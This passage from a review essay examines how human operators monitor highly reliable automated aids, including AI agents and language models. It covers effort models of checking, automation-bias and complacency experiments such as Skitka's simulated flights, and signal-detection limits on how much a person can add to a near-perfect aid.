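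The same condition applies to an operator whose machine improves. Suppose the operator halves their own misses, then halves them again. If each halving takes more effort than the one before, the elasticity is above 1 and a better machine reduces joint misses. If each takes the same effort, the elasticity is exactly 1 and joint misses don't change, as in the small model. If each takes less, a better machine makes joint misses more common until the operator stops checking.

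These differences can be large. Suppose an operator working with the machine that misses 10 per cent brings the joint rate down to 1 per cent. If each halving of the joint rate takes twice as much effort as the last, replacing the machine with one that misses 2 per cent lowers the joint rate to about 0.45 per cent, and one that misses 0.5 per cent lowers it to 0.22 per cent. If each halving takes 30 per cent less effort than the last, the operator stops checking with the 2 per cent machine, and the joint rate doubles to 2 per cent. In every version the operator does less as the machine improves. Whether the pair becomes safer depends on how much effort each halving takes in the particular job, which nobody can work out from theory alone.

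The small model also assumes that the machine's misses take no more effort to find than other problems. If the machine misses the hard cases, as the failure equations suggest it often will, k is lower for those cases and the joint miss rate is higher. People can also put effort into the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants tested and reviewed the agents' work, but their checks did not produce the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. Paying them to try harder might have led them to run more of the same tests, when they needed to know which evidence could reveal the defect.

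### When a worse machine might keep people working

The operator in the small model bears the whole loss from a miss. In practice, an organisation usually loses more than its operator does, and it can't see how hard the operator is looking. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines what such an organisation should do if it can choose how reliable its AI is and whether the AI or the person has the final say.

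In the paper's model, a person must choose among projects whose value is initially unknown. The AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability E, at no cost. The person learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which depends on the person's effort. If the AI has the final say, that effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. A better AI therefore gives the person less reason to work, which the paper describes as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

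Athey and colleagues work through a case in which the cost of effort rises with its square, so that the person chooses e = 1 − E. The organisation's payoff, as a share of the most it could get, is then:

payoff = E + α × (1 − E)²

Here α is the value to the organisation of the person's favourite project, relative to the organisation's own favourite. If α is 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 with no AI. With an AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time, it gets only 0.69, because the person's effort falls by more than the AI makes up for. The AI must succeed 75 per cent of the time for the organisation to do as well as it did without one. These figures overstate how well the person does without AI, because in this special case a person working alone always finds the answer.

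Athey and colleagues' argument for a less reliable AI concerns mediocre AIs and is much weaker when the AI is nearly perfect. In this example, an AI that succeeds 95 per cent of the time gives the organisation a payoff of 0.952, and the person contributes only 0.002 of that. Once the AI succeeds more than half the time, improving it further always raises the payoff, whatever the value of α, so an organisation with an excellent AI would lose by making it worse. They accept that an organisation would adopt a perfect AI and let it decide.

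Giving the person the final say can also preserve effort. The person then chooses e = 1 − β × E, where β is how much they value the AI's choice relative to their own favourite. If E is 0.9 and β is 0.5, effort is 0.55, compared with 0.10 when the AI decides. But the difference disappears when β is 1, and β is probably close to 1 for an operator watching for faults. The operator and the plant's managers both want the fault caught, and the operator has little reason to mind if the alarm catches it.

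In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the prediction about effort on recruiters who assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters given a lower-quality AI spent more time on the applications and judged them more accurately than those given a better one. The effect came from experienced recruiters, so a worse AI may help only when people have skills they would otherwise leave unused.

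An organisation can also keep the better machine and give people fewer cases. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This requires an AI whose confidence predicts its errors well, because nobody will check the cases where it is confident but wrong.

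### Whether less checking is complacency

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers were too quick to call people complacent for rarely checking a reliable machine. A person with several things to watch should look at each about as often as it needs checking. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures while looking elsewhere, so a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

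*Automation Bias* (Gadala, 2017) describes a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues kept the term "complacency" but argued that an investigator can blame an error on it only by showing that the person monitored the machine less often, or less attentively, than was optimal for that system. Some people do seem to check too little. Gadala cites a study in which people who made automation bias errors had cross-checked, on average, only 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings. That figure measures their checking against a complete check, however, and Moray argued that a complete check every time may not be worth the effort.

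The small model may explain why the two sides disagree about the same operator. Suppose the machine misses 0.5 per cent of problems, and a miss does ten times as much harm to the plant as to the operator. Judged by the harm to the operator, the best joint miss rate is 1 per cent. The machine already does better than that, so it is sensible for the operator to stop checking. Judged by the harm to the plant, the best rate is 0.1 per cent, so the operator should be catching four out of five of the machine's misses and is complacent to stop checking.

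A reprimand changes neither set of costs for long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, which would lower c, and rewarding good oversight, which would raise the operator's V. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them. If the plant inserted nine such errors for each real miss, and the operator suffered as much for overlooking a planted error as a real one, the operator would find it worthwhile to catch four out of five errors. The joint miss rate for real problems would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, which is the best rate for the plant.

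Incentives do less for an operator who is wrong about how often the machine misses problems. If someone believes that a machine misses 0.5 per cent of problems when it misses 5 per cent, they will stop checking and the pair will miss 5 per cent. If they had known the true figure, they would have checked enough to keep the pair's miss rate at 1 per cent. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, proposed replacing the word "complacency" with the questions of whether the person failed to perceive the risk and whether they perceived it and accepted it. Aerossurance applies this to a railway team in Doncaster who had a near miss in 2015. They had walked back along an open line that morning without incident, and assumed that they could do so again after lunch. People who judge a near-perfect machine by a few months of experience may make the same mistake, and the remedy is to give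 them figures on its failures.

### Missing more without slacking

All of these models explain the person's misses by trust in the machine or reduced effort. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that conscientious people can also miss things they would have caught unaided, and describe several ways this could happen. They accept that some people do hand over responsibility to the machine, as people loaf in groups. But in their research on breast cancer screening, the software's wrong output affected readers who said they mistrusted it.

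Attempts to improve the software can also lead radiologists to miss cancers. Software that misses fewer cancers usually produces more false prompts, meaning marks on harmless features. Radiologists feel that they should work out why each mark is there, and the time and attention this takes may keep them from finishing their search of the image. They may also dismiss a cancer the software found because its mark appears among obviously false ones. Telling these radiologists to trust the machine less would not help, because they are not relying on it. They need fewer false prompts or more time for each case. Another option, which Gadala mentions, is to show prompts only for features the radiologist has not already noticed.

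Readers may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is wrong, and they are right to. Suppose one woman in 100 has cancer, and the software marks 90 per cent of images with cancer and half of those without. An unmarked image has about a 0.2 per cent chance of showing cancer, and a marked one about 1.8 per cent. A reader with limited time will reasonably search the marked images more thoroughly. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", because it follows from correct reasoning about the evidence. But when the software misses a cancer, the reader has good reason to search that image, or that part of it, less thoroughly. The obvious remedy is to make readers search and record a provisional decision before they see any marks.

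The third mechanism affects what readers do about a feature they have already found. A reader working alone might recall a patient for further tests because of a moderately suspicious feature. With software, the same reader may not recall the patient unless the software marks the feature. Clinics can recall only a limited number of patients and still cope with the real cases. If the software leads readers to recall more people, they may compensate by requiring stronger evidence for the recalls they initiate themselves. Readers can therefore miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some they would have caught without the software.

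Gadala tested this with eye specialists and optometrists who decided whether to treat patients at risk of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A computer program estimated each patient's risk. Gadala compared the decisions that 23 participants made before they saw the estimate, when they knew it was coming and when they did not. Expecting the estimate lowered the share of decisions to treat from 58.3 to 49.6 per cent and raised the average risk at which participants began to treat from 17 to 29 per cent.

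After participants saw the estimate, their decisions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the advice may have undone the effect. The experiment also had no correct answers, so errors could not be counted. It supports the claim that people raise their threshold, but does not show that this harms patients. If it does, a clinic could let readers make more unprompted recalls, or cut the false prompts that use up its capacity.

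The rule that readers must decide before seeing the marks could make this third problem worse. Some screening programmes also forbid readers to withdraw a recall after seeing that the software has not marked the feature. This second rule protects patients whose cancers the software misses, but it also gives an unsure reader a reason to wait for the marks, since an early recall can't be undone. Alberdi and colleagues add that the extra step takes time, which could leave readers searching less thoroughly than before.

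## Experiments that compare monitoring with and without an automated aid

An experimenter can test whether an automated aid changes how people monitor by giving two groups the same task and only one group the aid. Neither group gets help with the problems the aid misses, so if the group with the aid overlooks more of them, the aid is the likely reason. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, and Skitka's report to NASA describes it in detail.

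### A simulated flight

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding job was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. If a student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The markers and gauges produced 100 events in 67 minutes, or one every 40 seconds on average.

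All the students had the gauges and the map, and half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The experimenters warned the students who had it that it could make both kinds of mistake, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events on which the aid was silent, while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, with an average of 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

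The aid made students miss events that they would otherwise have seen. It missed six events in 100, and students working alone missed 3 per cent of those six. If the aid had not affected the students who used it, they and the aid would together have missed 0.18 per cent of all events. They missed 2.44 per cent, more than 13 times as many. Events that were hard for both the aid and people cannot explain the difference, since students working alone caught 97 per cent of the events that the aid missed.

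The aided students still noticed 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, so they had not stopped looking. But an organisation that counted on 97 per cent would badly overestimate its safety.

### What the students added to the aid

Skitka's report gives each group's average total score and its average score on the 88 events. Subtracting the second from the first gives the group's average score on the remaining events.

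| Average score | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events on which it was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which it was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped the students a great deal when it was right, and this outweighed the harm when it was silent or wrong. The unaided group's total adds up only if the experimenters credited that group with all six events in the third row, presumably because people who receive no prompts cannot follow a wrong one. That seems fair if nothing was happening at those moments, but generous if the students should have pressed a different button.

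The students helped the aid much less. A machine that always followed the aid's instructions would have scored 88. The students corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors, a rescue rate of 47 per cent, but failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, for a net gain of 0.67 of a point. Many of the lost points, which still count against the pair, were probably slips, such as a late or mistaken button press by someone busy with the joystick, rather than decisions to overrule the aid.

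Even that small gain may be partly due to the scoring. The experimenters counted any response to the six silent events as a catch, even a wrong one, because it showed that the student had noticed something, but they counted only correct responses to the 88 ordinary events. Unaided students noticed 97 per cent of the silent events but responded correctly to only 82 per cent of the ordinary ones, so noticing an event often did not lead to the right response. If the aided students responded wrongly at the same rate after noticing a silent event, their total would fall to about 88.1, and they would have added almost nothing.

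If a better aid had been right on 99 events in 100, and the students had corrected its mistakes and made their own at the same rates, the students and the aid together would have scored about 94, five points below the aid alone. Most of that loss would come from making the students carry out instructions that a machine could have carried out itself. The loss would be smaller if the machine acted on its own and the students stepped in only when they saw a mistake.

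### Two discrepancies in the published accounts

In discussing the results, Skitka wrote that the aided students were 65 per cent accurate on the six silent events, although 2.44 misses out of six give 59 per cent. The 65 per cent is probably the error rate on wrong prompts, since students followed 3.92 of those six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the 1999 article, supports this reading. It gives 41 per cent as the share of silent events missed and 65 per cent as the error rate on wrong prompts.

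The second discrepancy concerns which group did better. In the abstract of the 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid "out-performed" those who had it, but in the NASA report the aided group has the higher total. Both can be true, because the unaided group did far better on the events the aid missed and worse on the much larger number it announced correctly. Alberdi and colleagues include both results in their summary of the study. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude, wrongly, that the aid made the students worse overall.

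### Why the aided students missed more

Overconfidence in the aid may not explain these results. When asked afterwards, the students estimated on average that it had announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. According to the effort models, so low an opinion should have made them check more. But the students may have started with a higher opinion and lowered it after seeing the aid fail, so their estimates at the end do not show what they believed while they were flying.

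Skitka also looked for attitudes that correlated with errors. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and markers missed more of the silent events (a correlation of 0.44), and so did students who believed following it made them more accurate. Those who thought it had often given wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. In the text, Skitka interprets this last result the opposite way, as showing that students with the most faith in the aid made the fewest errors. But in the table, errors correlate negatively with the share of events on which students thought the aid had given a wrong instruction. Students answered these questions after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done.

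The aided students were not significantly better at tracking with the joystick than those without the aid, and they rated the work as just as difficult and effortful. Any attention they took from the gauges therefore had no measurable benefit elsewhere. This counts against the more charitable explanation that they sensibly moved their attention to the joystick. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who argued that people often knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save mental resources for other tasks.

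Such an experiment cannot show whether the students failed to look at a gauge or looked and failed to react. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that records what participants look at. Participants supervised the air supply of a simulated space capsule and had to click on each reading to see it. In two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, which also recorded what participants checked, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. In one, 21 per cent of participants followed it, and in the other 75 per cent did. Most of those who followed it had not opened the readings they needed to verify it, and only a minority had checked everything. This suggests that the main problem is missing information, as the argument about reduced checking predicts, although some people see the contrary evidence and still follow the aid.

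Manzey and colleagues also compared three aids with a group of students who diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. The aids improved performance on the main and secondary tasks, and participants found the work less demanding. So an aid can free attention for other work, even though Skitka's aid did not. But after using the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved it, participants had difficulty when they had to go back to working by hand.

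### An experiment that found almost no difference

Aviation Today described Skitka's experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Ten years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had made a similar comparison for air traffic control in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They expected people to become dependent on the aid but found little sign of this.

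Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced these events, but it missed two of the 24, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Every student in both groups caught the early event that the aid missed. The late one was caught by 15 of the 20 students with the aid and 16 of the 20 without it.

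Thackray and Touchstone had so few observations that they could have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points worse with the aid to 11 points better. That excludes a fall as large as the 38 points in Skitka's experiment, even though the two aids were about equally reliable. Thackray and Touchstone's aid announced 92 per cent of the events it was meant to detect, and Skitka's announced 94 per cent.

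The aid slowed students down at first. Aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the early event, twice as long as unaided students. By the end of the session there was no significant difference, mainly because the unaided students had become slower. Each event stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so students could respond late and still catch it. Skitka's gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so an extra 14 seconds would have meant missing the problem. The two experiments' results may therefore differ partly because problems stayed visible for different lengths of time.

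Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their students stayed alert because the instructions made backing up the aid an important part of the job. As support, they noted that both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness. But Skitka's two groups also reported equal effort, even though one missed far more. Such ratings are therefore weak evidence that people check as carefully with an aid as without one.

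The design of the radar task is another possible explanation. Both groups also had to watch for aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs, which the aid did not help with. Anyone looking for the Xs had to keep scanning the altitudes, where the missed conflicts also appeared. The aided students found the Xs as quickly as the unaided ones throughout the session, which suggests that they had not stopped scanning. If this is right, people may keep checking what a machine checks when another task requires them to look in the same place.

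### Other work and steady machines

The radar students only had to monitor the screen, whereas Skitka's were also flying with a joystick. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that this difference matters a great deal. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people handled the tracking and fuel management of a simulated aircraft while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

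People detected 33 per cent of the machine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after only about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected nearly all the failures regardless of how reliable the machine was or whether its reliability changed.

This fits the results from the radar screen and suggests relieving the monitor of all other duties. But that would occupy one person full-time to catch a near-perfect machine's few errors, and the benefit may fade. The participants had plenty of failures to find, and the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited give reason to doubt that their attention would have lasted without so many. Even in Thackray and Touchstone's busier task, unaided students took an average of 20 seconds to notice a possible conflict in the first hour and 30 seconds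 in the second.

The finding about constant reliability is harder to explain by effort alone, because the constant group included people whose machine was steadily poor and who had good reason to check it. Perhaps a change in the machine's behaviour prompts people to look, whereas they get used to any steady rate of failure. However, the number of malfunctions missed also depends on how often the machine fails, and a machine that varies will usually fail more often. Suppose a steady machine misses 10 per cent of malfunctions and an uneven one alternates between missing 10 and 40 per cent. At the detection rates in this experiment, the person and machine together would miss 6.7 per cent of malfunctions with the steady machine and 4.5 per cent with the uneven one, so the uneven machine would be safer. But if the steady machine missed only 1 per cent, the two together would miss at most 1 per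 cent even if the person detected nothing, so a near-perfect machine should not be made erratic to keep its operator alert.

Other researchers varied how reliable the machine was. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people detected more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, as the effort models predict. But even people with the least reliable machine did worse at detecting problems than people who monitored by hand, so a machine does not have to be highly reliable to make monitoring worse. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) likewise found that people monitored highly reliable machines less well, especially when nobody had explained why the machine behaved as it did.

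### When the machine almost never fails

In most of these experiments the machine failed several times an hour, so it was far from nearly perfect. Skitka's aid was silent or wrong about once every five and a half minutes. By contrast, an alarm that misses one fault in 1,000, in a plant with one fault a week, will miss a fault about once in 19 years, and an operator might work with it for half a career without seeing it fail.

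Some experimenters have tried to come closer to that situation by letting the machine fail only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that when people had several tasks to do, fewer noticed the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) had participants watch for a single failure over three sessions. They flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays that an automatic system was also handling. Bailey concluded that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, and that people monitored a highly reliable system less well as they gained experience with it. They did worst when the displays were complicated.

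*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), the published version of this research, also reports that people trusted the system more and monitored it less well as it became more reliable. Bailey's participants with the most trust and confidence in automation were generally the poorest monitors. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, people relied on an aid that they rated below its true reliability. Trust built up by long success may reduce checking, but people can evidently check too little without such trust.

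Testing each participant with a single failure makes the experiment more realistic but the measurement much weaker, because each person gives only one result. If 15 out of 20 people notice the failure in one group and ten out of 20 in another, the difference could easily be due to chance. Repeated failures would give a more precise figure, but at realistic rates they take too long. With an aid that misses one event in 1,000, an experimenter working at Skitka's pace would need 67 hours with each student to observe six misses, or about 2,700 hours for forty aided students. Making the aid fail more often would shorten the experiment, but it would no longer show how people monitor a nearly perfect aid, because people respond to how often the machine fails.

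Any figure for a near-perfect machine is therefore an extrapolation. May and Bailey's results suggest that people would catch a smaller share of its errors than the 59 per cent in Skitka's study. The errors would probably also be harder to see than Skitka's silent events, and the unaided students caught almost all of those.

Evidence from pilots gives little reason to expect trained professionals to do better than students earning course credit, even though professionals have more at stake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of it, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study with a comparison group, 75 per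 cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

Manzey and colleagues describe another experiment with pilots, by Sarter and Schroeder, in which ice built up on either the wings or the tail of the aircraft, and each required a different response. Compared with pilots who had no aid, pilots with one made more correct decisions when the aid was right and fewer when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that its advice did not fit. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. These pilots were following wrong advice, so the results are better evidence about commission errors than about whether professionals notice a fault that the aid does not report.

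In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes*, Short (2026) asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether a school should close because of snow. Their automated forecast was right either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The design suits research on how people use an unreliable forecast, but even the better forecast was wrong too often to reveal much about someone who watches a machine for a year before its first mistake. Thackray and Touchstone thought that studying such rare failures might require long field studies, in which experimenters introduce occasional failures while people do their real jobs or a very close imitation of them.

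## Experiments on how well people use aids that are nearly always right

In most of the monitoring experiments, people could miss a fault because they never looked at the gauge. Other researchers ruled this out by showing people the evidence and the aid's answer together in every case, to measure how well they combine the two. In these experiments, people often overrule a good aid when they should have followed it, which seems to contradict the idea of automation bias.

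### Sensitivity and threshold

The experiments use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell a fault from normal running and how ready they are to report one.

Suppose an operator has to judge from a fluctuating temperature reading whether a valve has stuck. Readings are higher on average when it has, but the two ranges overlap, so a single reading rarely shows whether the valve has stuck. The operator's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the fluctuation. An operator with a d′ of 0 can only guess, while one with a d′ of 5 can be right almost every time.

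The operator must also choose a threshold, the reading above which to report a fault. With a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the operator catches 77 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 23 per cent of normal readings, and so is right 77 per cent of the time. If the operator lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, catches rise to 89 per cent and false alarms to 40 per cent. The operator now reports faults more readily but is no better at recognising them. Researchers can work out d′ from the two rates:

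d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of normal readings reported as faults)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from its middle.

The best threshold for reporting a fault depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm each kind of error does. A fault is more likely when an alarm sounds, so the operator should then report one on weaker evidence, and should require stronger evidence when the alarm is silent. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the operator and the alarm as one detection system, in which the two monitor noisy, partly overlapping sources of information. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold where the alarm would do best by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the whole system, whose performance also depends on the operator's workload and way of monitoring.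 An operator with time to check every warning may do well with a very sensitive alarm that would overwhelm a busier operator.

### The most a person can add

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best that two detectors can do together. It applies if their errors are independent and each passes on the full strength of its evidence:

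d′ of the pair = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

To reach this ideal, the operator must average the two sets of evidence, weighting each in proportion to its d′. Because the formula squares the values, the weaker detector adds little. An aid that is right 93 per cent of the time has a d′ of 3. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 could raise the pair's d′ to √(2.25 + 9), or about 3.35, which corresponds to 95 per cent accuracy. An aid that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a d′ of about 6.2, and the same operator could raise accuracy only to 99.93 per cent. These percentages assume that faults and normal readings are equally common and that both kinds of error are equally serious, as in most of the experiments.

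Most alarms give only a yes or a no, so an operator cannot tell a borderline answer from a clear-cut one and has less information for deciding whether to overrule it. *Online Supplement 1* (2025), which accompanies the experiment *Leaving money on the table* (2025), explains how to calculate the best possible result with such an alarm. The table applies both methods to an operator with a d′ of 1.5.

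| Aid alone is right | Aid's errors in 10,000 cases | Most the operator can remove, with graded evidence | Most the operator can remove, with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 668 | 200 | 48 |
| 99% | 100 | 27 | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 2.6 | 0.0002 |

An ideal operator would almost never disagree with the best yes-or-no aid, and would prevent one or two errors in 100 million cases. Meyer and Kuchar likewise found that a person and a yes-or-no aid help each other most when they are about equally good. A person with a d′ of 1 could raise an aid's d′ from 1 to about 1.3, but from 2 to only 2.06.

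Overlapping information lowers these limits. If the person's d′ is h, the aid's is a, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula for graded evidence becomes:

d′ of the pair = √((h² + a² − 2ρha) / (1 − ρ²))

When ρ is h divided by a, this equals a, so the person adds nothing. The correlation at which this happens falls as the aid improves. For the operator with a d′ of 1.5, it is 0.5 with the 93 per cent aid and 0.24 with the 99.9 per cent aid.

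Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested what happens when a person and an alarm rely on the same information. Participants looked for abnormal states in a system with the help of an alarm, while also doing an easy or a difficult tracking task. The information used by the person and the alarm was separate, partly shared or identical. The more they shared, the worse they were together at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm sometimes failed to do more good than harm, especially when the information overlapped. Elvers and Elrif thought such overlap was probably usual outside the laboratory.

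The theory underestimates how much people can help when they monitor some machines. It assumes that the machine errs because its evidence is noisy, and that the person's evidence is no clearer when the machine is wrong than when it is right. But an alarm can also fail because its sensor is broken, and the fault it misses may be obvious to anyone who looks at the tank. An operator can then overrule the alarm with confidence, and do much more good than the table suggests. The table applies to tasks such as reading a blurred image, where both the person and the machine must judge unclear evidence.

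### What people do with a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with that of seven rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's. In three experiments with about 110 people in all, participants decided whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, a hard task because the split was 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after every answer whether it was correct. Bartlett and McCarley told participants that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time and that they could disagree with it.

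Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time on their own and 90 per cent with the aid. The aid alone scored 93 per cent, so they would have done better by always copying its answers. An ideal user of its yes-or-no answers would have scored about 95 per cent.

The table shows how far each rule's prediction was above or below the d′ that participants achieved with the aid, across all three experiments.

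| Rule for combining the two judgements | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight the two sets of graded evidence by their quality | +1.00 |
| Weight the two sets of graded evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Move one's threshold by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is better, the person or the aid | +0.29 |
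| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93 per cent of the time | +0.11 |
| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The coin toss was the only thing participants did better than. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, so participants could have followed its firm answers and ignored its doubtful ones. They did no better than those who saw only "blue" or "orange". Awarding points for correct answers didn't help either. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) then presented the aid's evidence as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used it just as inefficiently.

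Participants' actual scores came closest to the rule of following the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements, but their pattern of answers did not fit that rule. Two other explanations fitted about equally well. People may have moved their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should, or each person may have followed the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, ranging from none for some people to all for others. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first explanation because it describes a tendency people share. It is also more hopeful for anyone who wants people to check machines, since people who use a threshold overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong.

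The threshold explanation predicts that people will fall further short of the ideal as the aid improves. For someone with a d′ of 2, the ideal shift in threshold is 0.2 standard deviations with an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, 1.6 with a 96 per cent aid and 3.5 with a 99.9 per cent aid. A person who hardly moves the threshold therefore falls only slightly short of the ideal with the first aid but far short with the last. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found this pattern with aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgements, but people came close to the ideal only with the 60 per cent aid, which didn't improve their judgements and was so unreliable that ignoring it was close to the best they could do.

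*Leaving money on the table* confirmed the result with 127 people and varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. Both findings follow if people shift their thresholds too little, since people should shift them further when their own evidence is weaker.

The problem also appears in tasks without coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Their results came closest to the coin-toss rule, under which the pair's accuracy is the average of the person's and the aid's. Under that rule, an operator who is right 77 per cent of the time and an aid that is right 99.9 per cent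 of the time would together be right about 89 per cent of the time. People would probably defer more often to such an accurate aid, but they would have to defer nearly always to avoid doing worse than the aid alone.

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people matched faces with help from facial recognition software. Here too, people consistently scored below the software alone and came closest to the least efficient rules.

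Experiments with language models give similar results. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* reports on 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI model's response and could then change their answers. They gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time alone and 85.1 per cent of the time when paired with GPT-4o, which scored 88.4 per cent by itself. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70 per cent of the time. In a simulation, a rule that followed it in 92 per cent of disagreements raised the score to 87.7 per cent.

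The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, scored 78.7 per cent alone and 79.5 per cent with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. So people's judgement can be worth keeping when the aid is mediocre and shows its reasoning. Meyer and Kuchar also cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto on warnings, in which people and an alarm together did better than either alone, so people sometimes use a good aid well.

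### Overruling too often and missing too much

People who give a good aid too little weight may still miss many of its errors. The aid's correct answers and its errors fall on different cases, so the same person can overrule too many of the first and accept too many of the second. The table shows calculated results for a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84 per cent of the time alone, and a yes-or-no aid that is right 93 per cent of the time. The second row uses the average shift in threshold that Bartlett and McCarley estimated in 2017.

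| What the person does | Aid's errors corrected | Aid's correct answers spoiled | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Shifts the threshold as far as participants did | 67% | 6% | 92% |
| Shifts it by the ideal amount | 38% | 1% | 95% |
| Always follows the aid | 0% | 0% | 93% |

The person in the second row misses 33 per cent of the cases that the aid gets wrong, twice as many as when working alone. A researcher who looked only at those cases would find automation bias. But the person also spoils six times as many correct answers as an ideal user would, and a researcher who looked at overall accuracy would conclude that people trust the aid too little. (The real participants scored about 90 per cent, probably because they differed from one another and the calculation uses their average.)

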